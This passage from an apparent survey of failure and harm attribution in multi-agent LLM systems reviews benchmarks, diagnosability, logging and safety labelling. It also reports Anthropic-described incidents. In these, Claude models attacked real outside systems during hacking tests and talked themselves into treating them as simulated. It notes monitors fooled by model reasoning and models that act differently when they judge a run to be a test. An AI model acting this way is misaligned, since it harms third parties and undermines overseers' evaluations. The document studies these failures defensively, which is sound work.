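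These cases only partly support the argument in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that judges score badly because benchmarks accept a single answer. GPT-5 named the labeled step in 7% of the uncertain cases and 53% of the other 15. For GPT-4o, the figures were 24% and 44%. Ambiguous labels lowered the scores, but GPT-5 still missed nearly half of the labels that the reviewers considered sound. With so few cases, these percentages are only rough.

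### Rules for breaking ties

When correcting any one of several steps could have saved the run, a benchmark that allows only one answer needs a rule for choosing among them. *ReCast* describes the root cause as "unique by definition", which is true only because its definition picks the earliest qualifying step.

Who&When has the same definition, but Zhang and colleagues told annotators to choose the agent that made the most serious mistake and then one of that agent's steps. Annotators had to name an agent even when none had made an obvious mistake, and the instructions allowed "some subjectivity". If one agent makes a small but decisive mistake early and another makes a serious one later, an annotator following the instructions would choose the later agent, even though the earlier agent fits the definition.

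Chen and colleagues attribute a failure to the earliest step at which it became inevitable. If a later component is supposed to catch an error, they consider the run recoverable until that component misses it. So when an agent invents a fact and a fact-checking verifier lets it pass, they blame the verifier.

Their formal definition is stricter than this because it requires every possible continuation to fail. An agent that behaves randomly can often recover by luck until it does something irreversible, so applying the definition literally would tend to put the blame very late in the run. In practice, the annotators presumably judged whether the agent could still reasonably be expected to recover.

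*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method with built-in tie-breaking. The system traces how errors spread through a run, selects up to four candidate steps, and asks a language model whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. If several would have, preset rules favor the step that introduced an error over those that passed it on. With GPT-4o, the system found 50.0% of the labeled steps in Who&When's generated systems and 32.8% in its hand-built ones. The experiments don't show how much the tie-breaking rules contributed to these results.

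These rules give different answers for the office assistant if R's lookup counts as a step and the failure is the stranger receiving the file.

| Rule | Component named |
|---|---|
| Earliest step whose correction would have prevented the failure (Who&When's definition) | R |
| Most serious mistake (Who&When's instructions) | R or W, depending on the annotator |
| Missed chance to recover (TraceElephant) | W |
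| Earliest step that someone could act on (SymFail) | R |
| Step that introduced the error (Liao and colleagues) | R |

People applying these rules can agree on what happened and still name different sources. A method that always names R here would be right under Who&When's definition and wrong under TraceElephant's, so a difference in its scores on the two benchmarks may come from the rules rather than its skill. Telling a method the rule may also raise its score. When Ma and colleagues added step numbers and a short reminder of the annotators' instructions to the judge's prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy on the hand-built systems rose from 6% to 24%. They made both changes at once, so the reminder's share of the gain is unknown.

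MP-Bench keeps every step that any annotator marked and ranks the steps by how many annotators marked them, so it doesn't need a tie-breaker. If all three experts marked R's answer and two marked W's approval, R's answer would rank first at 100% and W's approval second at 67%. This ranking is more informative than a single label, but like the Shapley ranking, it doesn't show whether an engineer has to repair one component or both.

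### The case for naming one component

Despite these problems, it is often reasonable to ask for a single label. Someone has to decide which component to inspect first, and Chen and colleagues argue that naming one lets developers focus their debugging and design a fix. A single label is also easy to score, so researchers can compare many methods on hundreds of runs.

A label can be useful without being the only correct one. Luan and colleagues point out that, in their own repairs, a symptom can guide a repair without identifying a unique root cause. When several different repairs would work, an engineer who knows only one of them can still fix the run. If the first repair doesn't work, the engineer can look for another label and try again.

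That procedure can go wrong when the failure needs a joint repair. In the example where T fills in its own old address, correcting R's record makes no difference on its own. An engineer who undoes every change that doesn't help will put the old record back before repairing T, so T's repair will seem useless too. A contract gives the engineer a reason to keep the first correction, because the record was wrong whether or not correcting it fixed the run.

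A single label is also riskier when the aim is to prevent the next failure. In the original example, repairing only R gets this customer's file to the right place, but the monitor, W, still lets wrong addresses through, so the next stale record could send another file to a stranger. Repairing only W would protect other customers but leave this one waiting for the file. The team can reasonably start with whichever problem is more urgent, as long as it repairs both components.

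## Whether the record can tell one component from another

An engineer can't apply any of the rules for choosing between R and W unless the trace shows what R returned. Diagnosability, the ability to tell two faults apart, requires an obtainable observation that fits one fault but not the other.

*Formal Verification of Diagnosability via Symbolic Model Checking* (2003) gives an exact test of whether a device's observable inputs and outputs are enough to distinguish the conditions an engineer needs to tell apart. Cimatti, Pecheur and Cavada define a critical pair as two runs with identical observable inputs and outputs but different conditions. They prove that a diagnosis program can always distinguish the conditions if and only if no critical pair exists. To search for a critical pair, they give two copies of a model of the device the same observable inputs and outputs, and a program checks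 whether the copies can end up in different conditions. The program analyzed large models of space transportation systems within seconds.

Nobody will notice a stuck valve until something tries to move it, so whether a fault can be diagnosed depends on what the system does as well as on its sensors.

Weak fault models need a different definition, because a faulty component may behave normally, so no observation can rule out its fault. *Diagnosability analysis without fault models* (Pucel, Mayer and Stumptner, 2009) compares the observations for which each fault is a minimal diagnosis. In the multiplier circuit without probes, {A1} is a minimal diagnosis whenever {M1} is, so separating them required a reading of X. {M1} and {M3} are never both minimal diagnoses for the same observation, since a fault in M1 alone affects only F and a fault in M3 alone affects only G. A designer can work this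 out before the circuit is built.

### Three causes of one wrong address

Suppose the office assistant sends a file to a customer's old address for one of three reasons. The customer may have moved without anyone updating the record. Someone may have tampered with an updated record by putting the old address back. Or R may have returned the current address, but L copied the old one from an earlier message.

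| What the team logs | Stale record | Tampered record | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where T sent the file | Old address | Old address | Old address |
| L's command | Old address | Old address | Old address |
| R's answer, as L received it | Old address | Old address | Current address |
| Changes to the record | Old address never replaced | Current address replaced by the old one | Current address left in place |

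If the team logs only the final action, it can't tell any two of these causes apart. Logging L's command as well would rule out T but wouldn't distinguish the three causes from one another. R's answer shows whether the model made an error or the record was bad, but telling a stale record from a tampered one requires the history of changes. The engineer also has to learn the right address from another source, such as the customer's complaint.

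Even the history may not be enough to identify the source of a change. An attacker using a clerk's account leaves the same entry as a clerk who restores the old address by mistake, so the team can't tell them apart unless it also kept the customer's original request. An unexpected change also doesn't prove that anyone meant harm. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes how agents that write to shared memory at the same time can leave it out of date. For example, an agent might read a customer's record before a clerk updates the address, then overwrite the update with its older copy. The team can detect this only if the log includes which version each writer had read.

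A record can also be correct but irrelevant. *SHIELDA* (2025) distinguishes outdated and poisoned memories from valid ones that an agent recalls in the wrong context. R would make this last mistake if it returned the record of another customer with a similar name. The log would then need to identify the record R chose. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a memory service that keeps much of this information, including which version of an entry is current and where it came from.

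Confusing these causes can lead a team to investigate the wrong component. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) found that attribution identified the model as the cause in all 64 cases they tested where the actual cause was corrupted shared memory.

### What fuller traces add

Chen and colleagues used TraceElephant, which contains 220 failed runs, to measure how much missing log entries matter. The runs come from three systems: Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task; Magentic-One, which has a fixed team; and SWE-Agent, a single agent that edits code. A program between each system and its language model copied every request and response, so the traces include the exact text the model received.

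The judge was GPT-4o, with tools for looking through the trace and access to the task's correct answer or test results. Chen and colleagues removed parts of the record to see how the judge's accuracy changed. They also added a replayable environment to the full record.

| What the judge had | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace and replay | 67% | 33% |
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
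| No system information (prompts, tools, code) | 57% | 23% |
| No component inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Inputs mattered most for finding the step, because they show whether a component made a mistake or worked correctly from bad information. Chen and colleagues also reviewed the runs in Who&When, which record only outputs, and judged that developers could not reliably find the source in at least 21% of them.

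Replay improved identification of the step by only three percentage points and of the component by about one. The judge proposed up to three suspicious steps, and the system reran each one with an altered request meant to avoid the suspected mistake. It then checked only the next three steps, not whether the task eventually succeeded. Chen and colleagues chose this limited form of replay because many of the failures came from design problems that a single correction wouldn't fix. We can therefore infer little from this result about the controlled reruns that Canale and Soulis used.

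Even with the full trace, the judge missed most of the labeled steps, so a reader can overlook evidence that the trace contains. In Magentic-One, the judge found 8% of the decisive steps in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third, probably because a bad plan often looks reasonable until something later goes wrong. A newer model might well do better, since the evidence was in the trace.

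### Ten planted faults

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, planted faults to see which ones a model could recognize from a trace. Their benchmark, AgentChaosBench, uses five multi-agent systems, including one that writes database queries and one that evaluates job candidates. Each system ran five inputs, once without a fault and once with each of ten fault types, for 275 runs in total. A program compared each faulty run with the clean run on the same input to check that the fault had fired. The model received a single trace, with all labels removed, and had to rank the possible fault types and identify the affected component.

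The best detector, DeepSeek-v4-pro, ranked the right fault type first in 24.8% of the 250 faulty runs, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It picked the right component in 31% of the 225 runs in which the fault had a specific location, and got both the component and the fault type right in 22%. The next table shows how often it included each fault type in its top three.

| Planted fault | Sign in the trace | Recognized (of 25) |
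|---|---|---|
| Tool returns an error | Error status | 24 |
| Request to another agent times out | Timeout error | 23 |
| Tool responds 15 seconds late | Long duration | 11 |
| Task goes to the wrong agent | Unexpected recipient | 10 |
| Another agent responds 15 seconds late | Long duration, mixed with normal work | 7 |
| Tool's output is altered | Different content from the clean run | 4 |
| Call goes to the wrong tool | Different tool from the clean run | 3 |
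| Agent repeats the same call | At least three identical calls | 2 |
| Guardrail's verdict is overridden | "Pass" where it should have blocked | 1 |
| Oversized response fills the model's context | Much longer output than in the clean run | 0 |

These low scores have different causes. The repeated calls are visible, and a short program could count them, so the detector missed evidence it had. An oversized response is harder to recognize without knowing the normal size. Qwen3-14B, a smaller model, recognized this fault 55 percentage points more often when it also had the clean run.

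A clean run didn't help with the overridden guardrail, a monitor that checks requests against a policy, because a forged "pass" looks the same as a real one. The engineer can tell them apart only by checking the request against the policy, which requires a contract for the guardrail. The log should record both addresses that W compared, since the word "approved" doesn't show whether W did its job.

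These scores are for general-purpose models given no examples, and four of the five detectors had 14 billion parameters or fewer. Zhang, Li and colleagues didn't test a simple rule-based detector, which would probably catch several of these faults easily.

### A fault that left no trace

The faults in AgentChaosBench were all meant to leave a sign, but a real fault may be in a part of the system that rarely runs. Zhu and Chang (2026) studied this problem in *When Are Aggregate Agent Traces Diagnosable?*, using a simulated hotel-pricing agent whose policy maps the time, the rooms left and the state of the market to a price level. They split the booking period into quarters, the inventory range into halves and the market range into thirds, which divided the policy into 24 components. They then ran the policy under three levels of demand, which gave 72 units, each a combination of one component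 and one demand level.

Each planted fault moved the price by one level in some of a component's cells, where a cell is one specific situation. The diagnostic program received only summaries of how much the pricing had shifted in each region, not the individual decisions.

What mattered was how often the agent visited the changed cells. Zhu and Chang measure this as

τ = normal visits to the changed cells / normal visits to all the component's cells

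averaged over faults in the two directions. Suppose a component has ten cells and 1,000 visits, and a fault changes nine cells that get only 10 visits between them. The fault affects 90% of the cells, but τ is 0.01, so it will barely show in the summaries.

The program checks whether it can assess a unit before it looks for a fault. It splits the clean data into 15 batches of 160 simulated episodes each and requires at least 14 batches to have enough visits to the component. It then requires at least 14 batches in which the clean and current data both have enough visits. If either check fails, it abstains.

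Of the 72 units, 55 passed the first check, and 54 of those passed the second. The 18 units that did not pass both checks got no verdict. The program abstained on all 44 planned tests in which the agent never visited the changed cells, and none of those tests showed a stable signal. Among assessable units, detection depended heavily on traffic. The table gives the results for faults spread at random over a component's cells.

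| Approximate share of visits affected | Faults detected (of 54) |
|---|---|
| 15% | 0 |
| 30% | 17 |
| 50% | 37 |
| 75% | 52 |
| 95% | 54 |

Traffic predicted detection much better than the number of changed cells did. When nothing was wrong, the program raised no false alarms on the 20 components it could assess, though with so few components the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%.

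Zhu and Chang originally set out to show the value of exact hitting-set search. In 12 development scenarios, they compared it with a greedy method that builds a diagnosis step by step without checking every alternative. Both methods chose the same components all 12 times and were right in nine. Some of the tests changed one component at a time and checked only that component's response, which produced conflicts containing just the planted component. In the cases that Zhu and Chang audited, applying these conflicts left nothing for either search to resolve, even though more than half of the conflicts across the scenarios contained several components.

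The same thing happened in the office assistant once the trace showed R's answer. Exact search could still be useful when the evidence leaves several explanations open, but the 12 scenarios in this experiment didn't cover that case. Zhu and Chang left localization out of their main test and make no claim about its accuracy.

The problem the study describes applies to any component that rarely has to do its job, such as W when nearly every address is correct, although the study covers only one simulator and one kind of fault, and a pricing policy is much simpler than a language model. Which components can be assessed also changes with traffic. In the hotel simulation, higher demand used up rooms faster and moved visits toward the low-inventory parts of the policy, so a fault visible in one season could be invisible in another.

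### The case for abstaining

If two faults produce the same record, any choice between them based on that record is a guess. A stronger judge or a more exact search can't help, because the record doesn't contain the information needed to distinguish them. A confident guess is also harmful, because the team will probably stop looking. If the answer is instead "unknown", with the missing record identified, the engineer knows what to check next.

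An example with invented numbers shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose R returned the old address, and the engineer thinks there is a 70% chance that the record is stale and a 30% chance that someone tampered with it. If the engineer wrongly assumes staleness, the attacker will return and cause 20 hours of work, so the expected loss is 0.3 × 20 = 6 hours. If the engineer wrongly assumes tampering, a security investigation will waste 8 hours, so the expected loss is 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 hours. If checking the record's history takes an hour and settles the question, the engineer should check before choosing.

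A diagnoser needs a way to decide when to abstain. The judge in *VerifyMAS* (2026) may return an empty list when it can't confidently identify a responsible agent. This option is easy to add to a prompt, but it relies on the judge detecting when its evidence is weak, and Han found that models often give definite verdicts that the records don't support.

*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise between naming one step and abstaining. Its method returns a continuous stretch of the run that contains the decisive step with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It requires a function that scores how likely any stretch is to contain the error, and a set of past failures with known decisive steps. The two-way version extends one stretch backward from the last step and another forward from the first, stops each before its score passes a threshold, and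 returns their overlap.

The method sets its threshold from past failures. For each one, it finds the lowest threshold that would have kept the decisive step. With 99 past failures and a target of 90%, it uses the 90th lowest of these thresholds. If the new failure comes from the same mix of runs as the old ones, the stretch will contain the decisive step at least 90% of the time. A poor scoring function makes the stretch longer, but the guarantee still holds. In the worst case, the method returns the whole run, which amounts to abstaining.

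However, the guarantee covers steps, not causes. A stale record and a tampered one both enter the run at R's answer, so even narrowing the stretch to a single step wouldn't distinguish them.

Abstention also has a weakness, because a program that always abstains never makes a mistake. To guard against this, Zhu and Chang report two detection rates, one for the units that passed both checks and one that counts the late abstention as a miss. The team may also have to act without an answer. If no history of the record exists, waiting won't produce one, and it may be sensible to both correct the address and change the passwords.

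### Restoring diagnosability

The best argument against abstaining is that the team can often change what it observes. *Sensor Placement for Online Fault Diagnosis* (Raju, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2022) gives the example of a five-gate circuit that adds two binary digits. When both inputs are 1, the carry output reads 0 instead of 1. One faulty gate could explain this, and so could certain pairs of faulty gates. The engineer can tell these explanations apart by trying different inputs or adding a sensor at one gate. For systems of around 500 components, the paper's program finds where to place sensors in a few minutes, and it can exclude unsafe tests.

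The office assistant's team could create a test customer whose old and current addresses both belong to the company. Running ordinary requests for this customer would show whether L and T handle a correct record properly. Giving W a wrong address on purpose would test the component that normal traffic hardly exercises. *ProbeAgent* (2026) automates part of this work. It takes an explanation of an observed failure, builds new tasks based on it and runs the same agent on them to check whether the error recurs. It collected 1,244 explained failures across 22 agent configurations.

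Tests work for faults that are still present, but they can't show which component changed a customer's record last month. The team has to log that information when the change happens. Diedrich, Heesch and colleagues point out in *Inferring Sensor Placement Using Critical Pairs and Satisfiability Modulo Theory* that industrial systems usually have only the sensors they need to operate, which leaves out much of what diagnosis needs. Many agents' logs probably leave out much of it too.

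A team can choose what to log by listing the faults it wants to distinguish and looking for critical pairs, which are pairs of runs that have different faults but produce the same log. *Symbolic Synthesis of Observability Requirements for Diagnosability* (Bittner, Bozzano and colleagues, 2012) automates this for aerospace systems with a program that ranks sufficient sets of observations by cost and by how soon they reveal the fault. The program needs a formal model of the system. *Which Buildings Are Artificial Intelligence-Ready?* (2026) uses a rougher method that needs only a list of possible causes and the kinds of data a building provides.

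| Log entry | What it helps separate |
|---|---|
| Full text that L received | Bad retrieval from a misreading by L |
| L's command and the address T used | L's error from a change made by T |
| Record's identity, version, author and earlier values | Stale, tampered and wrongly chosen records |
| Both addresses that W compared | A broken check from an outdated list |
| Versions of L and P | A new fault from one that was there before an update |

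The team should keep reading these entries after a repair. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) warns that outcome scores can't show whether the cause was fixed or the event merely stopped.

All this takes space and money. In AgentChaosBench, the median trace has about 108,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) and the longest about 638,000. Using DeepSeek to read all 275 traces cost $16.45 for the full text and $1.91 for a compact version, which gives each event one line with its duration, output size and a short preview. The detector was no less accurate with the compact version. But a preview could easily cut off the address that matters, so the team should keep the full text for cases where the compact version isn't enough.

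Privacy is harder to deal with, because a log of everything L has read becomes a second copy of much of the customer database. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in TraceElephant by using public benchmark tasks and a browser with no personal history, then filtering the traces and inspecting each one by hand. A company logging real customer data can't do the same, but it can replace sensitive fields with hashes, which Chen and colleagues mention as an option for released traces.

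Hashes suit the office assistant's contracts because checking most of them only requires testing whether two addresses are the same. The log can store a hash of each address, made with a secret key so that nobody without the key can identify customers by hashing likely guesses. An engineer could then find that R's answer differed from the current address, or that T changed the one in L's command, without reading either address. Hashes can't show whether an old message misled L, because that requires the message itself. A team might keep the full text for a few weeks and the hashes for a year. If a complaint arrived after six months, an engineer could still trace the error to L but could no longer find out what caused it.

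## Locating the source of harmful actions

Most of the evidence so far comes from failed tasks, where the failure was a sign of a fault. A harmful run may give no such sign. Suppose the office assistant sends a customer the right file at the right address but also attaches a letter about another customer. A test that checks only whether the customer got the requested file would pass this run.

*AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risks in workspace agents, recorded 4,461 unsafe runs. In 818 of them, the finished work showed no evidence of a problem, and the agent completed its task in 810 of those 818 runs. However, 98% of the unsafe runs left evidence at two or more stages, so someone who examined the whole run had a good chance of noticing the problem.

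Diagnosis therefore has to start by checking a safety requirement, whether or not the task succeeded. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this in 155 test cases. Each case gives an agent an ordinary request but hides something dangerous in the surrounding material, such as a helper script or a stored memory. A program written for that case then searches the run's files and records for one specific harm, such as leaked data.

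### When every component kept its contract

Let φ be the requirement that no file reaches anyone but its owner. Observing harm means observing that φ is false. This produces a conflict only if the contracts imply φ:

SD ∪ {¬AB(c) : c in COMPONENTS} implies φ

In the original example, the contracts ruled out an unblocked send to a wrong address, so the misdirected file produced conflicts.

None of the five contracts mentions attachments, so R, P, L, T and W can all satisfy their contracts even when the assistant attaches another customer's letter. There is therefore no conflict, and the only minimal diagnosis is the empty set.

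That result is correct, since no component did anything its contract forbade. The fault is in the requirements, which didn't make any component responsible for keeping other customers' letters out. The team could now give that job to L, T or W, but that wouldn't make the chosen component faulty in the earlier run, when it didn't yet have the job.

Harm can also come from the way the parts fit together. Suppose one tool reads staff records, another posts to a calendar that visitors can see, and a manager asks the assistant to list everyone's absences with the reasons. Both tools work and the assistant follows the request, but visitors can now see that an employee was ill. *RePolicy* (2026) includes a test set of 2,653 unsafe runs whose steps may look valid individually but cause harm together. Jin and colleagues also found that the pattern of failures depended on the combination of model and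 scaffold, so a model's test results in one scaffold may be weak evidence of its safety in another.

A team can search for such gaps before anything goes wrong by using a solver to check whether all the contracts can hold while φ is false. If so, the solver returns an example of a harmful run in which no component is broken. This works only if someone thought to write the harm into φ and the description includes the relevant details, such as attachments.

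### What a monitor adds to the diagnosis

A monitor's fault is usually a failure to act. The monitor W was part of every diagnosis of the misdirected file, but calling it faulty doesn't explain what started the harm.

*StepSafe* (2026) marks three points in an unsafe run: the first action that shows preparation for the harm, the first action that is itself unsafe, and the harm. It also labels the agent's own error separately from the source of the unsafe pressure, such as a malicious request. A malicious request alone doesn't make a run unsafe, because the agent may refuse it.

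If W's contract is to block unsafe commands, its omission begins at the second point. Giving no warning at the first point is a breach only if the contract also requires early warnings. That requirement would be hard to meet, since preparation for harm can look like ordinary work.

If the team never installed a monitor, no component failed to act, and the gap is in the design.

### Datasets that label the source of harm

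ATBench is a set of 1,000 synthetic agent runs, about half of them unsafe. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ATBench*, give each unsafe run three labels: where the risk came from, how the agent went wrong, and what harm resulted. There are 8 risk sources, 14 failure modes and 10 kinds of harm. The risk sources are:

| Where the risk entered | Categories |
|---|---|
| User's input | Malicious request; instructions hidden in an otherwise harmless prompt |
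| What the agent observed | Instructions hidden in outside content; unreliable information |
| Tools | Tampered tool description; malicious tool; corrupted tool output |
| The agent itself | Faulty reasoning or other model failure |

An outdated record in the office assistant would count as unreliable information, and L copying the wrong address would count as a model failure. The labels include no category for a monitor that missed something. Each run also has only one risk source, the earliest factor that introduced the unsafe condition, so the labels can't represent a diagnosis such as {R, W}.

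*AgentDoG* (2026) introduces a family of small models trained to detect unsafe runs and assign these labels. The table compares one of them with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026. The last row shows how often three people, independently labeling 50 of the unsafe runs, chose the official label.

| | Detecting unsafe runs (F1) | Risk source | Failure mode | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 33.6% | 13.5% | 30.2% |
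| AgentDoG, 4 billion parameters | 71.1% | 46.8% | 16.5% | 40.6% |
| People | Not tested | 84.7% | 67.3% | 84.7% |

Both models were much better at recognizing that a run was unsafe than at finding the cause. GPT-5.4 identified 73.8% of malicious user requests but almost none of the malicious tools. Engineers need more help with the tools, because they can recognize a malicious request by reading it but may not know that a tool is doing something it shouldn't.

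The labels were also hard to get right. After automatic filtering, five reviewers checked all 1,000 runs. They changed only 5 of the safe-or-unsafe verdicts but corrected at least one detailed label in 129 runs, about a quarter of the unsafe ones.

AgentDoG's advantage probably comes partly from familiarity with the data. The runs it was trained on came from the same kind of generator as the benchmark, although with different tools. On an earlier, 500-run version of ATBench, a 4-billion-parameter AgentDoG model identified 82.0% of risk sources and GPT-5.2 identified 41.6%. On the harder 1,000-run version, the figures were 46.8% and 29.5%, a drop of about 35 percentage points for AgentDoG and about 12 for GPT-5.2.

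*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) labels entries in the trace instead of categories. Its 1,351 runs consist of 532 unsafe actions, 410 refusals and 409 actions that served the user's task. Each run has one primary entry, which Chen, Sun and colleagues consider the root cause. An unsafe action may also have an attack chain, which shows how a harmful influence spread, and an execution chain, which shows how the agent carried the action out. In one run, a user built up a pretext over several messages (the attack chain), then gave the decisive instruction (the primary entry), and the agent used its tools to reach stored credentials (the execution chain).

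They tested two simple ways of finding the primary entry, both based on the probability that a language model assigns to the recorded action. The incremental method reveals the trace one entry at a time:

score(i) = log p(action | entries 1 to i) − log p(action | entries 1 to i − 1)

The leave-one-out method removes one entry from the full history and measures how much the action's average log-probability per word falls. The table shows how often each method ranked the primary entry first for unsafe actions. The last row is a simple baseline calculated from the reported counts.

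| Method | Primary entry just before the action (189 runs) | Further back (342 runs) | All 531 runs tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | 41.3% | 30.1% | 34.1% |
| Leave-one-out | 85.2% | 36.8% | 54.1% |
| Always choose the previous entry | 100% | 0% | 35.6% |

The incremental method did no better than always choosing the previous entry. Leave-one-out did better, but mostly when the source was right next to the action. It was also much better at finding execution chains than attack chains, which engineers need in order to learn how a harmful influence got in. In each of the three sources of runs, its top three choices included 64% to 90% of the entries in the execution chains but only 21% to 29% of those in the attack chains.

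Neither method reruns the agent, so even if removing an entry makes the recorded action less likely, the agent might still have caused the same harm in another way. The labels also have limits, because language models helped write them and some runs may have other plausible explanations.

A payment example in *AgentDoG* shows what this kind of scoring can add. A user asked an agent to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei, and the contact search returned three people with that name. The tools all worked, but the agent assumed that the user meant a coworker and paid him without asking. The AgentDoG model gave the step containing this assumption a score of 0.40. The model it was trained from gave the step −0.26, lower than its score for the message confirming the payment. This is a single chosen case, but it suggests that an agent should be required to ask before paying when several people match a name.

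### Four incidents during cybersecurity tests

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during tests of their hacking ability. In each test, the model had to find a piece of secret text on a fictional company's computers. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

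Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of those systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a security company's database. When the test environment shut down an internal research model's target machine after 24 hours, the model searched elsewhere and broke into an unrelated system. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its target unreachable, tried to abandon the task and later entered another outside party's system.

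Safety requires that a test affect only the systems that belong to it, whether or not the model finds the secret text. Mythos 5 was still working on the exercise when its session timed out, and an investigation of the failed task would have focused on why it hadn't solved it.

The contracts in the next table follow from Anthropic's account of what each part should have done.

| Component | Contract | What went wrong | Change that could have prevented the harm |
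|---|---|---|---|
| Test network | Have no route to the internet | A route was open | Check every route before starting |
| Prompt | Describe the environment correctly and say which systems are in scope | It denied that there was internet access and set no limits on where to look | Correct the description and list the permitted systems |
| Model | Attack only systems it has permission to attack | It attacked outsiders' systems | Train it to stop when permission is doubtful |
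| Live monitor | Stop a run that reaches the real internet | None was in place | Install one |
| Command for abandoning a task (Opus 4.6 only) | End the run when the model uses it | It didn't work | Repair it |

The open route and the false statement in the prompt are clear breaches of contract. The missing monitor is a gap in the design, so it can't be part of a diagnosis unless someone lists the test procedure as a component. If the model also broke its contract, the minimal diagnosis for the first three incidents is {network, prompt, model}.

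The hardest question was whether the model belonged in that set, and Anthropic changed its answer. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The model's contract depended on a truthful prompt, but the prompt had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat what they found as simulated.

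By September, Anthropic had tested whether the models had enough evidence to notice the mistake. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident in isolation and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified the system as real in only 1% of its steps, described the results as part of the simulation in 72%, and did not address the question in the rest. The comparison isn't exact, because the copies had to answer a direct question, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain it fully.

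The false statement about the internet is an even weaker excuse for Opus 4.7. In its reasoning, the model described the company's website and users as real, and assumed they were part of the exercise because it could reach them. When Anthropic later asked who had given permission to attack a real company, the model always conceded that nobody had.

Anthropic now calls the configuration error the proximate cause and the models' behavior a second failure. It believes the incidents would not have happened if the network had been isolated, but also that Claude should behave well when other protections fail. Several components were faulty, and repairing any one of them might have prevented the incidents.

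Another incident provides some independent evidence against Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the model also took unauthorized actions on the live internet in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, so the misconfiguration discussed above can't have been the cause.

As the developer, Anthropic can also look for faults in how it trained the model. It produced two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without a set of exercises on respecting boundaries, partly because employees found it more usable. It now considers omitting those exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, training with a broader set of such exercises lowered the median score for biased reasoning from 4 to 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. Anthropic still found no single root cause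 for the behavior.

### What edited reruns and monitors showed

Anthropic also edited the text the models saw and reran them from chosen points in the records. Changes that stopped one model did not always stop another.

| Model | Text added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Hints that the systems were real | No clear change in its actions |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated one |
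| Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems were in scope, just before its next action | It stopped in 90% of reruns |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% |
| Internal research model | Permission to give up if the environment had failed | It always gave up within four turns of losing its target |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | It acted on the real site in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% without the record |
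| Opus 4.7 | A notice from the site that access was forbidden | It acted on the real site in 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator that access was forbidden | It never acted on the real site |

These results help distinguish faults that caused similar harm. Opus 4.7 already treated the company as real, so more evidence of that made no difference, but a clear lack of permission did make a difference. Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that its target might be real when the hints were present, but it went ahead anyway. Telling both models only that their targets were real would therefore have been a poor fix.

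The reminder results give some reason to doubt Anthropic's suggestion in July that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet, since a reminder lost much of its effect after three turns and Mythos 5 took about 1,900 actions. But Anthropic inserted the reminders when the model was already close to doing harm. A rule at the start might have kept it from choosing that path, but these reruns didn't test that.

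Anthropic then ran several monitors on the records of the first three incidents. Its newest live monitors, built to detect models leaving their test environments, reliably caught the behavior. A monitor from its coding product would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's, possibly because its instructions allowed normal hacking exercises.

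Another monitor, which reviews runs afterward, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's mistaken statements that everything was simulated. It flagged about half when given the actions without the model's reasoning. The monitor's error was therefore not independent of the model's.

### When the model responds to being tested

Most reruns of harmful actions have to use a simulation. This is a serious problem if the model behaves differently when it classifies a situation as a test, because the rerun then changes one of the possible causes of the harm.

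A model that behaves better under test may do nothing wrong in the rerun, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that the fault was in the network or the prompt. A model that is more reckless in simulations may do harm in the rerun that it would not do in real use, and the engineer may wrongly blame the model.

Anthropic's evidence so far is of the second kind. Anthropic built a simulated version of the hacking exercise and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. Mythos 5 treated either the whole environment or the people in it as fake in all of its harmful runs.

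The models were right that the systems were simulated. The result could mean that they would hold back if the systems were real, or that they would talk themselves into calling real systems simulated, as Mythos 5 did in the incident. The simulation can't distinguish between these explanations, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world. It also warns that future models may recognize tests and behave better during them, which would make the results too reassuring.

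Comparing edited and unedited reruns doesn't fully solve the problem, because the edit itself may make the run look more or less like a test. Suppose L does harm in 10% of runs that it takes for tests and 60% of runs that it takes for real. An engineer deletes a message that has nothing to do with the harm, but the gap makes the conversation look staged. (These figures are invented.)

| | Unedited | Edited |
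|---|---|---|
| L takes the run for a test | 50% | 80% |
| L does harm | 35% | 20% |

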